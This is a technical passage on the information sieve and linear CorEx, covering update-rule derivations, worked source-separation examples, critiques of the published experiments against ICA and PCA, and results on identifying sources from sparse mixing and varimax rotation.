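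To assign a remainder value to a sample, the sieve takes the bar for the sample's Y, finds the stretch for its Xᵢ, and picks a piece of that stretch at random, with probability proportional to its length. For example, if Y = 0 and Xᵢ = 0, it picks the first piece with probability 8/9 and the second with probability 1/9. The pieces have the same lengths in both bars, so the remainder is independent of Y. Each piece of a given bar belongs to only one value of Xᵢ, so the remainder and Y together determine Xᵢ.

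The same two conditions appear in the functional representation lemma, which guarantees that a variable satisfying them always exists. Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026) note in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* that this variable is not unique. Suppose that Y is a fair coin flip and Xᵢ is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. One valid remainder records only whether the copy is right. It has two values and, on its own, carries no information about Xᵢ. Another has three values, which indicate that Xᵢ is 0 regardless of Y, 1 regardless of Y, or equal to Y. It carries 0.2 bits about Xᵢ, the most that any valid remainder can carry according to a formula that Coban and colleagues derive for binary factors. The decomposition theorem holds for both remainders, so the sieve's objective does not favor either one.

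### Unmixing three binary sources

Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested the discrete sieve on a small source-separation problem. They mixed three independent binary sources into four observed variables, using a matrix with the rows (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, −1), (1, 2, 0) and (−1, 1, 0):

x₁ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃,
x₂ = 2s₁ − s₃,
x₃ = s₁ + 2s₂,
x₄ = −s₁ + s₂.

The sieve stopped after three layers, and its three factors were the three sources. The mutual information between the factors and the variables reproduced the pattern of zeros in the mixing matrix. None of the factors depended on an earlier one, so the sieve used three layers to recover a single layer of structure.

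The amounts can be worked out by hand if each source is a fair coin flip scored 0 or 1. The four mixtures have entropies of 1.81, 2, 2 and 1.5 bits, and their joint entropy is 3 bits, so the total correlation is 4.31 bits. As a first factor, s₁ would explain 1.81 bits, s₂ would explain 0.81 and s₃ only 0.31. Taking the sources in that order gives:

| Layer | Factor | Remainders of x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Dependence explained |
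|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | s₂ + s₃, s₃, s₂, s₂ | 1.81 bits |
| 2 | s₂ | s₃, s₃, constant, constant | 1.50 bits |
| 3 | s₃ | all constant | 1.00 bit |

The gains add up to 4.31 bits, as the theorem requires.

This is an easy problem. It has no noise and more observed variables than sources, and some of the mixtures nearly reveal the sources by themselves. For example, each of the four possible values of x₃ determines both s₁ and s₂. The sources are also non-Gaussian, so ICA's identifiability theorem covers this case. The demonstration shows that the sieve can separate sources, but not that it can do so where ICA fails.

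Ver Steeg and Galstyan also warn that the sieve may find a different set of independent components, even when a linear solution exists. One reason is that the remainder can be chosen in more than one way. Once s₁ is known, x₃ has two equally likely values. The remainder can label them so that it equals s₂, as in the table, or so that it indicates whether s₁ and s₂ agree. For fair coins, the second choice is also independent of s₁ and meets both conditions. Comon's theorem does not rule it out, because the theorem compares only linear ways of unmixing the data, and agreement is not a linear function of s₁ and s₂. With nonlinear factors, even non-Gaussian sources can have several independent descriptions, much as Gaussian sources do under rotation.

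The sieve leaves a variable unchanged when it already meets both conditions, which removes some of this freedom. In the three-variable example, the sieve keeps X₃ rather than a record of whether X₃ and Y₁ agree. This rule cannot settle the choice for x₃, which does depend on s₁.

The sieve's main advantage for discrete ICA is speed. A competing method by Painsky, Rosset and Feder finds the globally best solution, but its computation time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The sieve's computation time grows linearly, but it guarantees only that the components become more independent.

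### Remainders that keep growing

The number of values a variable can take may grow with each layer. *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) states the functional representation lemma with a limit on this number. For a binary factor and a variable with k values, a remainder with at most 2k − 1 values always exists. A binary variable may therefore need three values after one layer, five after two and nine after three. After twelve layers, the limit is 4,097. Every layer has to estimate how often each value occurs with each value of the factor, and a fixed data set cannot have enough examples of each when there are thousands of rare values.

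A construction that gives the remainder less entropy would help, but Shkel and Yadav (2023) explain in *Information Spectrum Converse for Minimum Entropy Couplings and Functional Representations* that minimizing that entropy is equivalent to a known NP-hard problem. They cite a greedy algorithm that always comes within about 1.44 bits of a lower bound. That gap is small for a variable with high entropy, but it is larger than the entropy of any binary variable, which is at most 1 bit.

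Ver Steeg and Galstyan instead let each variable gain only one value per layer. They merge the rarest remainder values into others so that the second condition holds but the first can fail. Some information about Y then leaks into the next layer, and they subtract this leak when reporting how much dependence the sieve has explained.

They applied this version to 50,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 black or white pixels. The pixel count is close to the 768 entries of a GPT-2 Small activation, though each pixel has only two possible values. They ran the sieve for twelve layers and found that the pixels' total correlation is at least about 40 bits. Ver Steeg and Galstyan thought that further layers could have explained more if the growing remainders had not made estimation difficult.

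Their compression experiment on the same kind of images suggests they were right. Coding each pixel separately took about 297 bits per image. A single-layer sieve, whose factor had 100 values instead of two, reduced this to 243 bits. Its remainder marked the pixels that differed from the most likely image given the factor's value, which avoids the random draws of the standard construction. Saving 54 bits is possible only if the total correlation is at least about 54 bits, so the twelve binary factors had accounted for no more than three quarters of it.

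Ver Steeg later called the discrete sieve "impractical for most real world problems". Applying it to a network's activations would also require binning every continuous activation before the first layer. The linear sieve avoids both problems because it computes each remainder by subtracting a multiple of the factor, so every variable stays a single number no matter how many layers follow.

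## The linear sieve and its update rule

The linear sieve keeps the layered scheme of the discrete version but makes each factor a weighted sum of the observed variables. It also treats the data as jointly Gaussian, so every entropy in the objective reduces to the logarithm of a variance. With these two restrictions, one short formula is enough to fit a factor.

### A linear factor with noise

Take the factor to be Y = w·x, with one weight for each observed variable. Exact sums of continuous variables cause a difficulty that the discrete sieve does not have. If Y is a copy of X₁, then Y determines X₁ to infinitely many decimal places, so I(X₁;Y) and I(X;Y) are both infinite, and the objective subtracts one from the other. Ver Steeg and colleagues regard infinite precision as unphysical and add a little noise while they fit the factor:

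Y = w·x + ε,

where ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the data. The size of the noise is arbitrary. Doubling both the noise and the weights only doubles Y, which changes no mutual information.

Write ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the data, and assume that every variable has mean 0. The correlation between Xᵢ and Y is

ρᵢ = ⟨XᵢY⟩ / √(⟨Xᵢ²⟩⟨Y²⟩).

For jointly Gaussian variables, the mutual information depends only on this correlation: I(Xᵢ;Y) = −½ log(1 − ρᵢ²). The logarithm here is natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A correlation of ½ gives 0.144 nats. Once all of x is known, only the noise in Y remains uncertain, so I(X;Y) = ½ log⟨Y²⟩. The dependence that the factor explains is therefore

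TC(X;Y) = −½ Σᵢ log(1 − ρᵢ²) − ½ log⟨Y²⟩.

The first term grows as Y becomes more correlated with individual variables. The second is a charge for the total information that Y carries.

### Deriving the rule

Rescaling a variable does not affect the objective, so let every Xᵢ have variance 1 for the moment, and let C be the covariance matrix of the data. Because the noise is independent of the data, ⟨XᵢY⟩ is entry i of Cw. By the definition of the correlation, it is also ρᵢ√⟨Y²⟩. Hence

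w = √⟨Y²⟩ C⁻¹ρ.

Putting this into ⟨Y²⟩ = wᵀCw + 1 and solving gives

⟨Y²⟩ = 1 / (1 − ρᵀC⁻¹ρ).

The objective is now a function of the correlations alone:

−½ Σᵢ log(1 − ρᵢ²) + ½ log(1 − ρᵀC⁻¹ρ).

At a maximum, its derivative with respect to each ρᵢ is zero, which means that

ρᵢ / (1 − ρᵢ²) = (C⁻¹ρ)ᵢ / (1 − ρᵀC⁻¹ρ).

The published derivation has a misprint at this step, with (1 − ρᵢ)² in place of 1 − ρᵢ², but the rule it arrives at is correct. By the two identities above, the right side equals wᵢ√⟨Y²⟩, so the inverse matrix drops out. Returning to the original units gives the update rule:

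wᵢ = ⟨XᵢY⟩ / (⟨Xᵢ²⟩⟨Y²⟩ − ⟨XᵢY⟩²).

The right side depends on the weights through Y, so the sieve starts from random weights and applies the rule repeatedly.

Ver Steeg and colleagues compare the rule to Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. The numerator has this form, but the denominator gives much more weight to correlations close to 1. When the variables have equal variance, a correlation of 0.9 gets about seven times the weight of a correlation of 0.5.

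The weights are sensible when several variables are noisy copies of one source, Xᵢ = Z + εᵢ, where Z has variance 1 and the noise has variance σᵢ². Any two copies have covariance 1. A factor that explains all of it must satisfy ⟨XᵢY⟩⟨XⱼY⟩ = ⟨Y²⟩ for every pair. With three or more copies, this is possible only if every ⟨XᵢY⟩ equals √⟨Y²⟩, up to a common sign, and the rule then gives

wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ²√⟨Y²⟩).

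A copy with noise variance 4 gets a quarter of the weight of a copy with noise variance 1. The best linear estimate of Z weights the copies in the same proportions.

### Running the algorithm

One layer of the sieve takes six steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every variable.
2. Draw each starting weight from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/(√n σ), where n is the number of variables and σ is the standard deviation of the variable in question.
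3. Compute w·x for every sample, and from it the averages ⟨XᵢY⟩ and ⟨Y²⟩.
4. Replace every weight using the update rule.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the objective changes by less than 10⁻⁸.
6. Subtract from each variable the part that Y predicts, and pass the remainders to the next layer.

The program does not need to sample noise in steps 3 to 5, because the noise averages out of ⟨XᵢY⟩ and adds exactly 1 to ⟨Y²⟩.

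The procedure finds only a local maximum, so Ver Steeg and colleagues typically run it from ten random starts and keep the solution with the highest objective. In their experiments on synthetic data, the error fell by a roughly constant factor at each update, though they do not prove this rate. Convergence was slower on real data sets, where the error also oscillated.

Each update takes two passes over the data, one to compute Y and one to compute its covariance with every variable, so the amount of computation is linear in the number of variables. For a million activations from GPT-2 Small, with 768 entries each, that is about 1.5 billion multiplications. Linear scaling matters most for data with many thousands of variables and few samples. With a million samples of 768 variables, it is more efficient to compute the covariance matrix C once and then get the averages in step 3 from Cw, which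 takes about 590,000 multiplications per update.

### Data that are not Gaussian

The sieve can run on data of any distribution, but if the data aren't Gaussian, its objective no longer measures the true mutual information. An optional first step reduces this problem by transforming each variable separately so that its own distribution is Gaussian. One way to do this is to sort the values and replace each with the Gaussian value of the same rank. With 1,000 samples, the largest value becomes about 3.1, however extreme it was. Ver Steeg and colleagues also mention a parametric method for variables with heavy tails.

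If two variables are each Gaussian, −½ log(1 − ρ²) is a lower bound on their mutual information, even when they are not jointly Gaussian. So if the inputs and Y were each Gaussian, the sieve would maximise a lower bound on the dependence it explains. But Y is a sum of the inputs, and a sum of Gaussian variables may not be Gaussian unless they are jointly Gaussian. Ver Steeg and colleagues acknowledge this but generally ignore it. They suggest that a later method could also transform Y, or add a term for its non-Gaussianity, as ICA does.

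The transformation can also break the linear model of activations. If the original activations satisfy x = As, the transformed ones generally do not, because applying a nonlinear function to each entry separately turns a sum of feature directions into a nonlinear mixture.

### Two sources and four variables

A small example shows what the objective rewards. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent Gaussian sources with variance 1, and give each source two noisy copies:

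X₁ = Z₁ + ε₁, X₂ = Z₁ + ε₂,
X₃ = Z₂ + ε₃, X₄ = Z₂ + ε₄,

where every noise term has variance 1. Each observed variable then has variance 2. The two copies of one source have covariance 1 and correlation ½, so each pair contributes 0.144 nats, and the total correlation is 0.288 nats.

Suppose first that Y uses only the first pair, with weight a on both variables. Then ⟨X₁Y⟩ = 3a and ⟨Y²⟩ = 6a² + 1, and the update rule becomes

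a ← 3a / (3a² + 2).

It stops changing at a = 1/√3, or about 0.577. At that point ⟨Y²⟩ = 3 and each squared correlation is ½. The factor explains

log 2 − ½ log 3 = 0.144 nats,

which is all of the dependence in the first pair.

Without the 1 that the noise adds to ⟨Y²⟩, the iteration would alternate between a and 1/a and never settle.

A factor that blends the two sources explains about half as much as a factor for a single source. If all four variables have the same weight b, the update rule stops changing the weights at b = 1/√15, or about 0.258. Each variable's squared correlation with the factor is then 1/6, and the factor explains 0.071 nats.

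The difference comes from the logarithms in the first term of the objective, which make that term larger when the same total squared correlation is concentrated in fewer variables. If the blend's weights are raised until ⟨Y²⟩ is 3, as it is for the single-source factor, the second term is the same for both. The single-source factor has two squared correlations of ½, which contribute 0.693 nats to the first term. The blend has four of ¼, which have the same total but contribute only 0.575 nats. Subtracting the second term, 0.549 nats, leaves 0.144 nats for the single-source factor and 0.026 for the blend.

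The update leaves the blend unchanged, but the blend is not stable. If the weights start at (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), one update gives (0.327, 0.327, 0.188, 0.188), and ten give (0.576, 0.576, 0.003, 0.003). Near the end, each update halves the two small weights. If the second pair starts with the larger weights, the updates lead to Z₂ instead, which has the same score.

Because the example has only two copies of each source, the objective does not determine the weights uniquely. Any factor Y for the first pair explains the full 0.144 nats if its correlations with X₁ and X₂ multiply to ½. Equal weights meet this condition, and so does the extreme case Y = X₁, since X₁ and X₂ have no remaining dependence once X₁ is known. The objective therefore identifies the right pair, but the starting weights determine how the factor divides its weight between the two copies. Equal weights are more accurate,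 giving w·x a correlation of 0.82 with Z₁, compared with 0.71 if only X₁ has weight. A third copy would remove the ambiguity, because three pairwise conditions fix three correlations.

### Removing the factor

The linear sieve computes the remainder of each variable by subtracting its best linear prediction from Y:

X̄ᵢ = Xᵢ − (⟨XᵢY⟩/⟨Y²⟩) Y.

The remainder is uncorrelated with Y, so it is independent of Y if the variables are jointly Gaussian. In that case, both conditions on a remainder hold, because adding the prediction back also restores Xᵢ.

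The formula leaves open whether Y still includes the noise from the fitting step, and the answer matters. In the four-variable example, suppose that it does. With equal weights, ⟨X₁Y⟩ = ⟨X₂Y⟩ = √3 and ⟨Y²⟩ = 3, so

⟨X̄₁X̄₂⟩ = 1 − (√3 · √3)/3 = 0.

The first two remainders are uncorrelated because the factor has explained all the correlation between X₁ and X₂. X₃ and X₄ pass through unchanged. The next layer learns Z₂, which explains the other 0.144 nats of total correlation, leaving none.

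Ver Steeg and colleagues, however, make the factor deterministic after fitting it, and set y = w·x. The covariance ⟨X₁Y⟩ is still √3, but ⟨Y²⟩ falls to 2, so the sieve subtracts more of Y:

X̄₁ = X₁ − ½(X₁ + X₂) = ½(X₁ − X₂),
X̄₂ = X₂ − ½(X₁ + X₂) = ½(X₂ − X₁).

The source cancels, leaving only the difference between two noise terms in each remainder. The two remainders are exact negatives of each other, so the layer has turned a moderate dependence into a correlation of −1.

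The next layer can fit this as if it were structure. If it puts weights c and −c on the first two remainders and none on the others, each update doubles both weights, so the dependence that the factor appears to explain, ½ log(1 + 2c²), grows without limit. Some starting weights still lead to Z₂, but Z₂ explains only 0.144 nats. The sieve keeps the run with the highest score, so its second factor would be noise.

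Having more variables per source weakens the effect. With k equally noisy copies of one source, the deterministic remainder of each copy is its difference from the average of all k, and any two remainders have a correlation of −1/(k − 1). The table compares two possible second factors when every noise term has variance 1. One copies a single remainder of the first source, and the other recovers the second source.

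| Variables per source | Correlation of remainders | Explained by copying a remainder | Explained by the second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | unlimited | 0.144 nats |
| 3 | −0.5 | up to 0.288 nats | 0.347 nats |
| 10 | −0.11 | up to 0.056 nats | 2.27 nats |
| 50 | −0.02 | up to 0.010 nats | 15.4 nats |

With three copies the second source is only slightly ahead, and with ten the leftover correlation hardly matters.

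One defect remains for any k. Multiplying the deterministic remainders by the layer's own weights and adding them up always gives exactly zero, since

w·x̄ = w·x − (wᵀCw/⟨Y²⟩) w·x = 0.

The covariance matrix of the remainders therefore has no inverse, although the derivation of the update rule used one. Ver Steeg and colleagues note this requirement and suggest imagining a tiny amount of independent noise on each variable. That makes the algebra valid, but in the example with two copies, the false factor still explains about 6.2 nats if the added noise has a variance of one millionth.

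These figures come from the published formulas, not from an experiment. A program may treat the noise differently, and a test on simulated data from the four-variable model would show which version it uses. After one layer, the remainders of the pair that the factor explained should have a correlation of 0 if the program keeps the noise and −1 if it drops the noise entirely. A value in between, which is −½ with equal weights, would suggest that the program subtracts a noiseless factor but leaves the extra 1 in ⟨Y²⟩.

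Keeping the noise has a price if the factor itself is the desired output. In the example, the noisy Y has a correlation of only 0.67 with the source, compared with 0.82 for w·x. A program could use both, reporting w·x as the factor but removing the noisy Y from the data. It would not even need to draw the noise to find the next layer's weights, because it can compute the covariance of the noisy remainders directly:

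C − (Cw)(Cw)ᵀ / (wᵀCw + 1).

### Only the covariance matters

The formula for the remainders' covariance depends only on C and w. So does the update rule, since ⟨XᵢY⟩ is an entry of Cw, ⟨Y²⟩ is wᵀCw + 1, and ⟨Xᵢ²⟩ is a diagonal entry of C. Each layer's weights therefore depend only on the covariance matrix and the random starts. Two data sets with the same covariance matrix give the same factors, even if one is Gaussian and the other is made up of features that are absent 98 percent of the time.

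The linear sieve cannot detect dependence that does not appear in the covariance. For example, the sum and difference of two fair coin flips are dependent but uncorrelated, so the sieve finds no factor with a positive gain, although ICA can separate the flips. Transforming each variable separately does not help, because one of the two centred variables is always zero and a symmetric transformation preserves this.

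The linear sieve and ICA use different statistical structure in the data. ICA begins its search only after whitening has removed every covariance between variables, and the linear sieve can extract nothing without those covariances.

Even so, the sieve extracts more from a covariance matrix than principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to summarise one. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most. In the four-variable example, the variance is the same along (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and every other combination of the two sources' directions, when each is scaled to length 1, so PCA cannot distinguish them. The sieve's objective can, because it scores the correlation with each observed variable separately before adding the scores.

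The sieve therefore depends on the choice of axes. Rescaling one variable does not affect it, whereas PCA would give more weight to a variable measured in smaller units. But rotating the data, so that each new variable mixes several old ones, changes which factor scores best. In the example, rotating each pair into a scaled sum and difference, (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and (X₁ − X₂)/√2, makes all four variables uncorrelated. The sieve then finds no dependence to explain, even though the sources are still present.

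### No more factors than dimensions

The deterministic sieve also limits the number of factors. After the first layer, every remainder is uncorrelated with Y₁, so any weighted sum of remainders is too. The second factor is such a sum, and removing it leaves remainders uncorrelated with both factors. Later layers repeat this, so all the factors are uncorrelated with each other. Each one is a linear combination of the original variables, so in d dimensions there can be at most d of them, as in standard ICA.

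The same limit follows from the covariance matrices. Each deterministic layer removes one dimension of variation from the data because its remainders satisfy w·x̄ = 0, so every remainder is zero after d layers.

In the general scheme, each layer also passes its factor to the next, which might seem to allow later factors to build on earlier ones. Ver Steeg and colleagues count this among the differences between the sieve and older methods that search for one projection at a time. In the linear version, the update rule undoes it. Suppose that the second factor is Y₂ = U + vY₁ + ε, where U is a combination of the remainders. Because Y₁ is uncorrelated with U, the rule gives

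v ← v / (⟨U²⟩ + 1).

The weight on the earlier factor shrinks at every update as long as U is not zero. Stacking more linear layers therefore adds factors side by side but does not build a hierarchy.

The limit of d factors applies to the deterministic version. If the factors keep their noise, each one adds randomness that was not in the data. The remainders then never lose a dimension, so the number of dimensions no longer limits the number of uncorrelated factors. The extra factors would still use no information about the data beyond the covariance matrix.

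### Fitting the factors together

The sieve chooses its factors greedily and never revises an earlier one, which Ver Steeg and colleagues named as a possible limitation. *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2017) introduced an alternative, linear CorEx, which fits all the factors jointly and so needs no remainder. Kerby and colleagues later applied linear CorEx to their digit classifier.

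The joint method fixes the number of factors in advance and gives each one its own noise, as in the sieve's fitting step. It then tries to minimise

TC(X|Y) + TC(Y),

the CorEx objective for a layer of factors, where Y now stands for all of them together.

By itself, this objective cannot identify Gaussian sources. In the four-variable example, one noisy factor for each pair brings the objective to zero. Replacing the two factors with their scaled sum and difference keeps it at zero, because the new factors are independent and carry the same information.

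An approximation that Ver Steeg and Galstyan introduce to save computation breaks the tie. The exact objective requires the best prediction of each Xᵢ from all the factors, which involves inverting a matrix. They replace it with a simpler prediction. For variables scaled to variance 1, it is

νᵢ = (1/(1 + rᵢ)) Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ Yⱼ/√⟨Yⱼ²⟩,

with Bⱼᵢ = Rⱼᵢ/(1 − Rⱼᵢ²) and rᵢ = Σⱼ RⱼᵢBⱼᵢ,

where Rⱼᵢ is the correlation between factor j and variable i. This prediction is exact if each variable depends on only one factor. Otherwise it can be worse than the best one, and the objective rises. In the example, it is exact for the two original factors, but for their sum and difference it raises the objective by 0.078 nats. The formula therefore favours solutions in which each observed variable belongs to a single factor, without imposing this as a constraint.

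The joint method shares the sieve's main restriction, because its objective also depends only on variances and covariances. The computation per update grows linearly with the number of variables, the number of samples and the number of factors.

To their surprise, Ver Steeg and Galstyan found that their optimiser worked better for weak correlations in noisy data than for strong correlations with little or no noise. They suspect that nearly noiseless data create sharp local optima that trap the search. As a remedy, they fit the factors to an artificially noisy covariance matrix first,

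(1 − ε²)C + ε²I,

where ε is now a number that sets the amount of noise and I is the identity matrix. They start at ε = 0.6, lower it in steps to zero, and begin each fit from the weights of the previous one.

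## The source-separation experiments and what explains them

Ver Steeg and colleagues ran their main tests of the linear sieve on artificial data, so that they could compare its factors with the true sources. The data come from a larger version of the four-variable example. There are m independent Gaussian sources with variance 1, and each has k noisy copies among the observed variables:

Xᵢ = Zⱼ + εᵢ,

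where source j is the only parent of variable i. In the mixing matrix, every row has a single 1 and m − 1 zeros. With ten sources, 90 percent of the entries are zero.

Each variable's noise level depends on its capacity, Cᵢ = ½ log(1 + 1/σᵢ²), which is the mutual information between the variable and its parent. Here σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ. Ver Steeg and colleagues fixed the total capacity C of each source and split it at random among its copies, so sources with more copies have noisier copies.

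### One source

The first test had one source, a total capacity of 4 and 500 samples. If 100 copies shared this capacity equally, each would have a noise variance of 12 and a correlation of only 0.28 with the source. Together they would still contain enough information to estimate the source well, because with capacity in nats, their best linear combination has a correlation of at least 0.94 with the source, however many copies there are.

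Ver Steeg and colleagues compared the sieve with eight standard methods, including PCA, ICA, factor analysis and k-means clustering. They scored each method by the absolute correlation between the source and the method's component, averaged over ten random data sets. Almost every method did well with few variables, but only the sieve kept a high score as the number grew. Its results also varied least between data sets.

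Part of this advantage comes from the scale of the variables, which affects PCA but not the sieve. Capacity is split randomly, so some copies get almost none and are extremely noisy. Among 100 copies, the noisiest usually has a noise variance above 1,000. The source adds a variance of only 100 along the direction that weights all copies equally, so the first principal component mostly follows the noisiest variable. Dividing every variable by its standard deviation before running PCA would remove most of PCA's disadvantage, but Ver Steeg and colleagues do not describe doing this. The ICA program they used starts from the principal components, so it has the same problem.

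Factor analysis is a more informative comparison. It models each variable as a weighted sum of hidden factors plus its own noise, and estimates both the weights, called loadings, and the noise variances. Rescaling a variable does not distort its results, and with a single factor there is no rotational ambiguity, so its lower score with many variables must come from the difficulty of fitting the model to 500 samples.

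### Ten Gaussian sources

The claim about ICA rests on the second test, which used ten sources, each with a total capacity of 12, and 10,000 samples. Every method had to return ten components. For each source, Ver Steeg and colleagues took the highest absolute correlation with any component, then averaged these values over the sources. They again used ten data sets for each number of copies. The sieve recovered the sources, while ICA and factor analysis did not.

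A method can do fairly well on this score without separating the sources at all. If it finds exactly the right ten-dimensional space but chooses its axes at random, each source will resemble at least one of the ten axes by chance, and the average score will be about 0.6. The best linear estimate of the sources would score at least 0.98. A method can gain up to the difference by choosing the right rotation.

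Noisy variables can push ICA's initial principal components away from the right space, though standardising the variables would largely prevent this. Even when ICA starts in the right space, it cannot tell Gaussian sources from their rotations, because every rotation is equally independent. Factor analysis has the same problem, because rotating its factors does not change how well they fit the data.

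### Brain images, faces and classification

Ver Steeg and colleagues also tested the sieve and ICA on simulated functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity at many locations in the brain over time. The simulator combined 27 realistic spatial components, each with its own time course. Judged by eye, the sieve's components matched the true map well and ICA's looked worse. They did not score the match numerically, and they call the result preliminary.

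The comparison also used an unfavourable form of ICA. It treated brain locations as variables and moments in time as samples, so it searched for independent time courses. Brain-imaging researchers more often search for independent spatial maps, with locations as the samples. A component confined to a small patch of the brain is close to zero at most locations, so its map is strongly non-Gaussian, as ICA requires. Spatial ICA would therefore have been a stronger baseline for the sieve.

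The paper's remaining experiments do not test source separation. Ver Steeg and colleagues applied the sieve to photographs of faces, which have no known sources to recover. They showed its leading components beside those of PCA and reconstructed faces from 20 components. They also used the sieve to compress two data sets before classification. On GISETTE, with 5,000 variables, the sieve, PCA and factor analysis did about equally well. On MADELON, with 500 variables, the sieve was the most accurate, with factor analysis about five percent behind and PCA about ten. All three methods were most accurate on MADELON with five dimensions, the number of hidden factors its designers intended.

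These tests classified the data with a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which uses only the distances between data points. Rotating the factors leaves those distances unchanged, so the accuracy would be the same if a rotation had blended several sources into every factor. The accuracy measures how much useful information the factors keep as a group.

### What a rotation does to the zeros

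ICA compares rotations by the distribution of the resulting components. The sieve can distinguish them because it also depends on how the components connect to the observed variables. In the four-variable example, rotating the two sources by 45 degrees gives

U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2, U₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2.

These are again independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and they describe the data equally well, but the loadings change:

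| Variables | Loadings on Z₁ and Z₂ | Loadings on U₁ and U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| X₃, X₄ | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

No zeros remain, and the sieve's objective favours factors concentrated on few variables. Ver Steeg and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of common information. In the original model, each piece of shared information is in one source, while after a rotation, predicting any single variable requires all the sources. They offer this as an argument, not as a proven theorem about when the sieve succeeds.

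The sieve succeeds in the 2016 experiment because the true sources happen to be the ones with sparse connections. It has not overcome the Gaussian rotation problem in general. Suppose instead that U₁ and U₂ are the real sources, such as two physical signals that each reach all four sensors. The data would have exactly the same distribution as before, so the sieve would still return estimates of Z₁ and Z₂. Even without noise, these would have a correlation of only 0.71 with either real source.

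The sieve uses only the covariance matrix, so it does not benefit from the sources being Gaussian and would do equally well if they were not. ICA, however, needs non-Gaussian sources to determine the rotation. The experiment combines Gaussian sources, which ICA cannot separate, with a mixing matrix that suits the sieve especially well.

### Identifying sources from sparse connections

Work on sparse mixing by other researchers supports this explanation. The simplest case is the 2016 model itself, in which two variables are correlated only if they share a parent. With enough data, sorting the variables into correlated groups reveals which source each one belongs to. Within a group, the covariance of two variables is the product of their loadings, so three variables are enough to calculate a loading:

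λ₁² = σ₁₂σ₁₃/σ₂₃,

where σᵢⱼ is the covariance of variables i and j.

Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, use a formula of this kind and study variables with several parents. They assume the positions of the zeros are known and ask whether the covariance matrix then determines the loadings. Every factor needs at least three observed variables. With two, the covariance gives only the product of the loadings, the same ambiguity the sieve has with two copies of a source. More zeros do not always help, because removing connections can leave a factor with too few variables.

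The covariance matrix can still determine the loadings when factors share some variables. In one example, three factors connect to six variables. Each factor has one variable to itself and shares one with each of the other two factors. The covariance matrix determines almost every set of loadings with this pattern, up to sign, although the best-known criterion for identifiability, from 1956, fails to confirm it.

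A method for source separation has to find the zeros as well. Abrahamsen and Rigollet prove that this is possible for random sparse matrices. In their model, each entry of A is nonzero with probability θ, and the nonzero values are Gaussian. If θ is small enough, an efficient algorithm recovers all the columns from the covariance matrix, up to order and sign, with high probability. The sources need only be uncorrelated, so they can be Gaussian, and there can be more of them than observed variables. Each observed variable can also have its own independent noise.

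The algorithm shows how the zeros help:

1. It picks two variables with a nonzero covariance. When A is very sparse, they usually share exactly one source. Suppose their loadings on it are 1 and 2.
2. It compares their covariances with every other variable. A variable with loading 5 on this source, and no other link to the pair, has covariances of 5 and 10. One with loading −3 has covariances of −3 and −6. The ratio is 2 both times.
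3. It looks for the most common ratio. Variables with other links to the pair give scattered ratios, so the most common one marks variables that belong to the shared source.
4. It uses these variables to estimate all the loadings on that source, taking medians so that a few misleading covariances do no harm.
5. It subtracts the source's contribution from the covariance matrix and starts again.

This works only if overlaps between sources are rare. For s sources, θ must stay below a constant divided by roughly √s. With 1,000 sources and 1,000 variables, each source can affect about 30 variables, up to a constant factor not specified in the theorem. Each source must also affect enough variables to leave a pattern that can be found. Estimating the covariance matrix accurately enough takes on the order of s² samples, or about a million for 1,000 sources. These guarantees apply to this algorithm,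 not to the sieve, although both extract one source at a time from the covariance.

A third result replaces the random matrix with explicit conditions on the pattern of zeros. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) considers equal numbers of sources and variables without noise. The method selects the matrix with the fewest nonzero entries among all those that reproduce the covariance. The central condition is that the supports of any two columns of A must differ in more than one entry, where a column's support is the set of variables that its source affects.

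A small example shows why. Suppose that

x₁ = s₁, x₂ = s₁ + s₂.

The first source affects both variables and the second affects only x₂, so the supports differ in one entry. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees gives another description of the same data:

x₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, x₂ = √2 u₂.

Both mixing matrices have three nonzero entries, so counting zeros cannot distinguish them. Ng and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary in general. It is also sufficient if A can be made triangular by reordering its rows and columns and the covariance satisfies no extra equations by numerical coincidence. The earlier conditions of Zheng, Ng and Zhang were stricter because they ruled out any source whose variables are a subset of another source's.

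Ng and colleagues tested the idea with ten sources. When all of them were Gaussian, their method recovered the mixing much better than FastICA did. FastICA did no better on data that met their conditions than on other data, so a sparse mixing matrix doesn't help a method that ignores the zeros. With 1,000 samples, their method's accuracy stayed fairly stable as the share of Gaussian sources rose from none to all, while FastICA's declined. FastICA could still do well when only a few sources were Gaussian.

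### Varimax, the missing baseline

Psychologists worked on the same rotation problem long before ICA existed. Factor analysis gave them factors that they could rotate freely, and in the 1930s Louis Thurstone proposed choosing a rotation that makes many loadings zero. In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned this idea into a formula called varimax, which is still the most popular way to rotate factors. Rohe and Zeng (2022), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, explain why it works. For n variables with loadings λᵢⱼ, varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

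V = Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²)² ].

The expression in brackets is the variance of each factor's squared loadings. It is large when a factor has a few strong loadings and many near zero. In the four-variable example, V is 0.5 for the original sources. After the 45-degree rotation, all the squared loadings equal ½, so V is 0.

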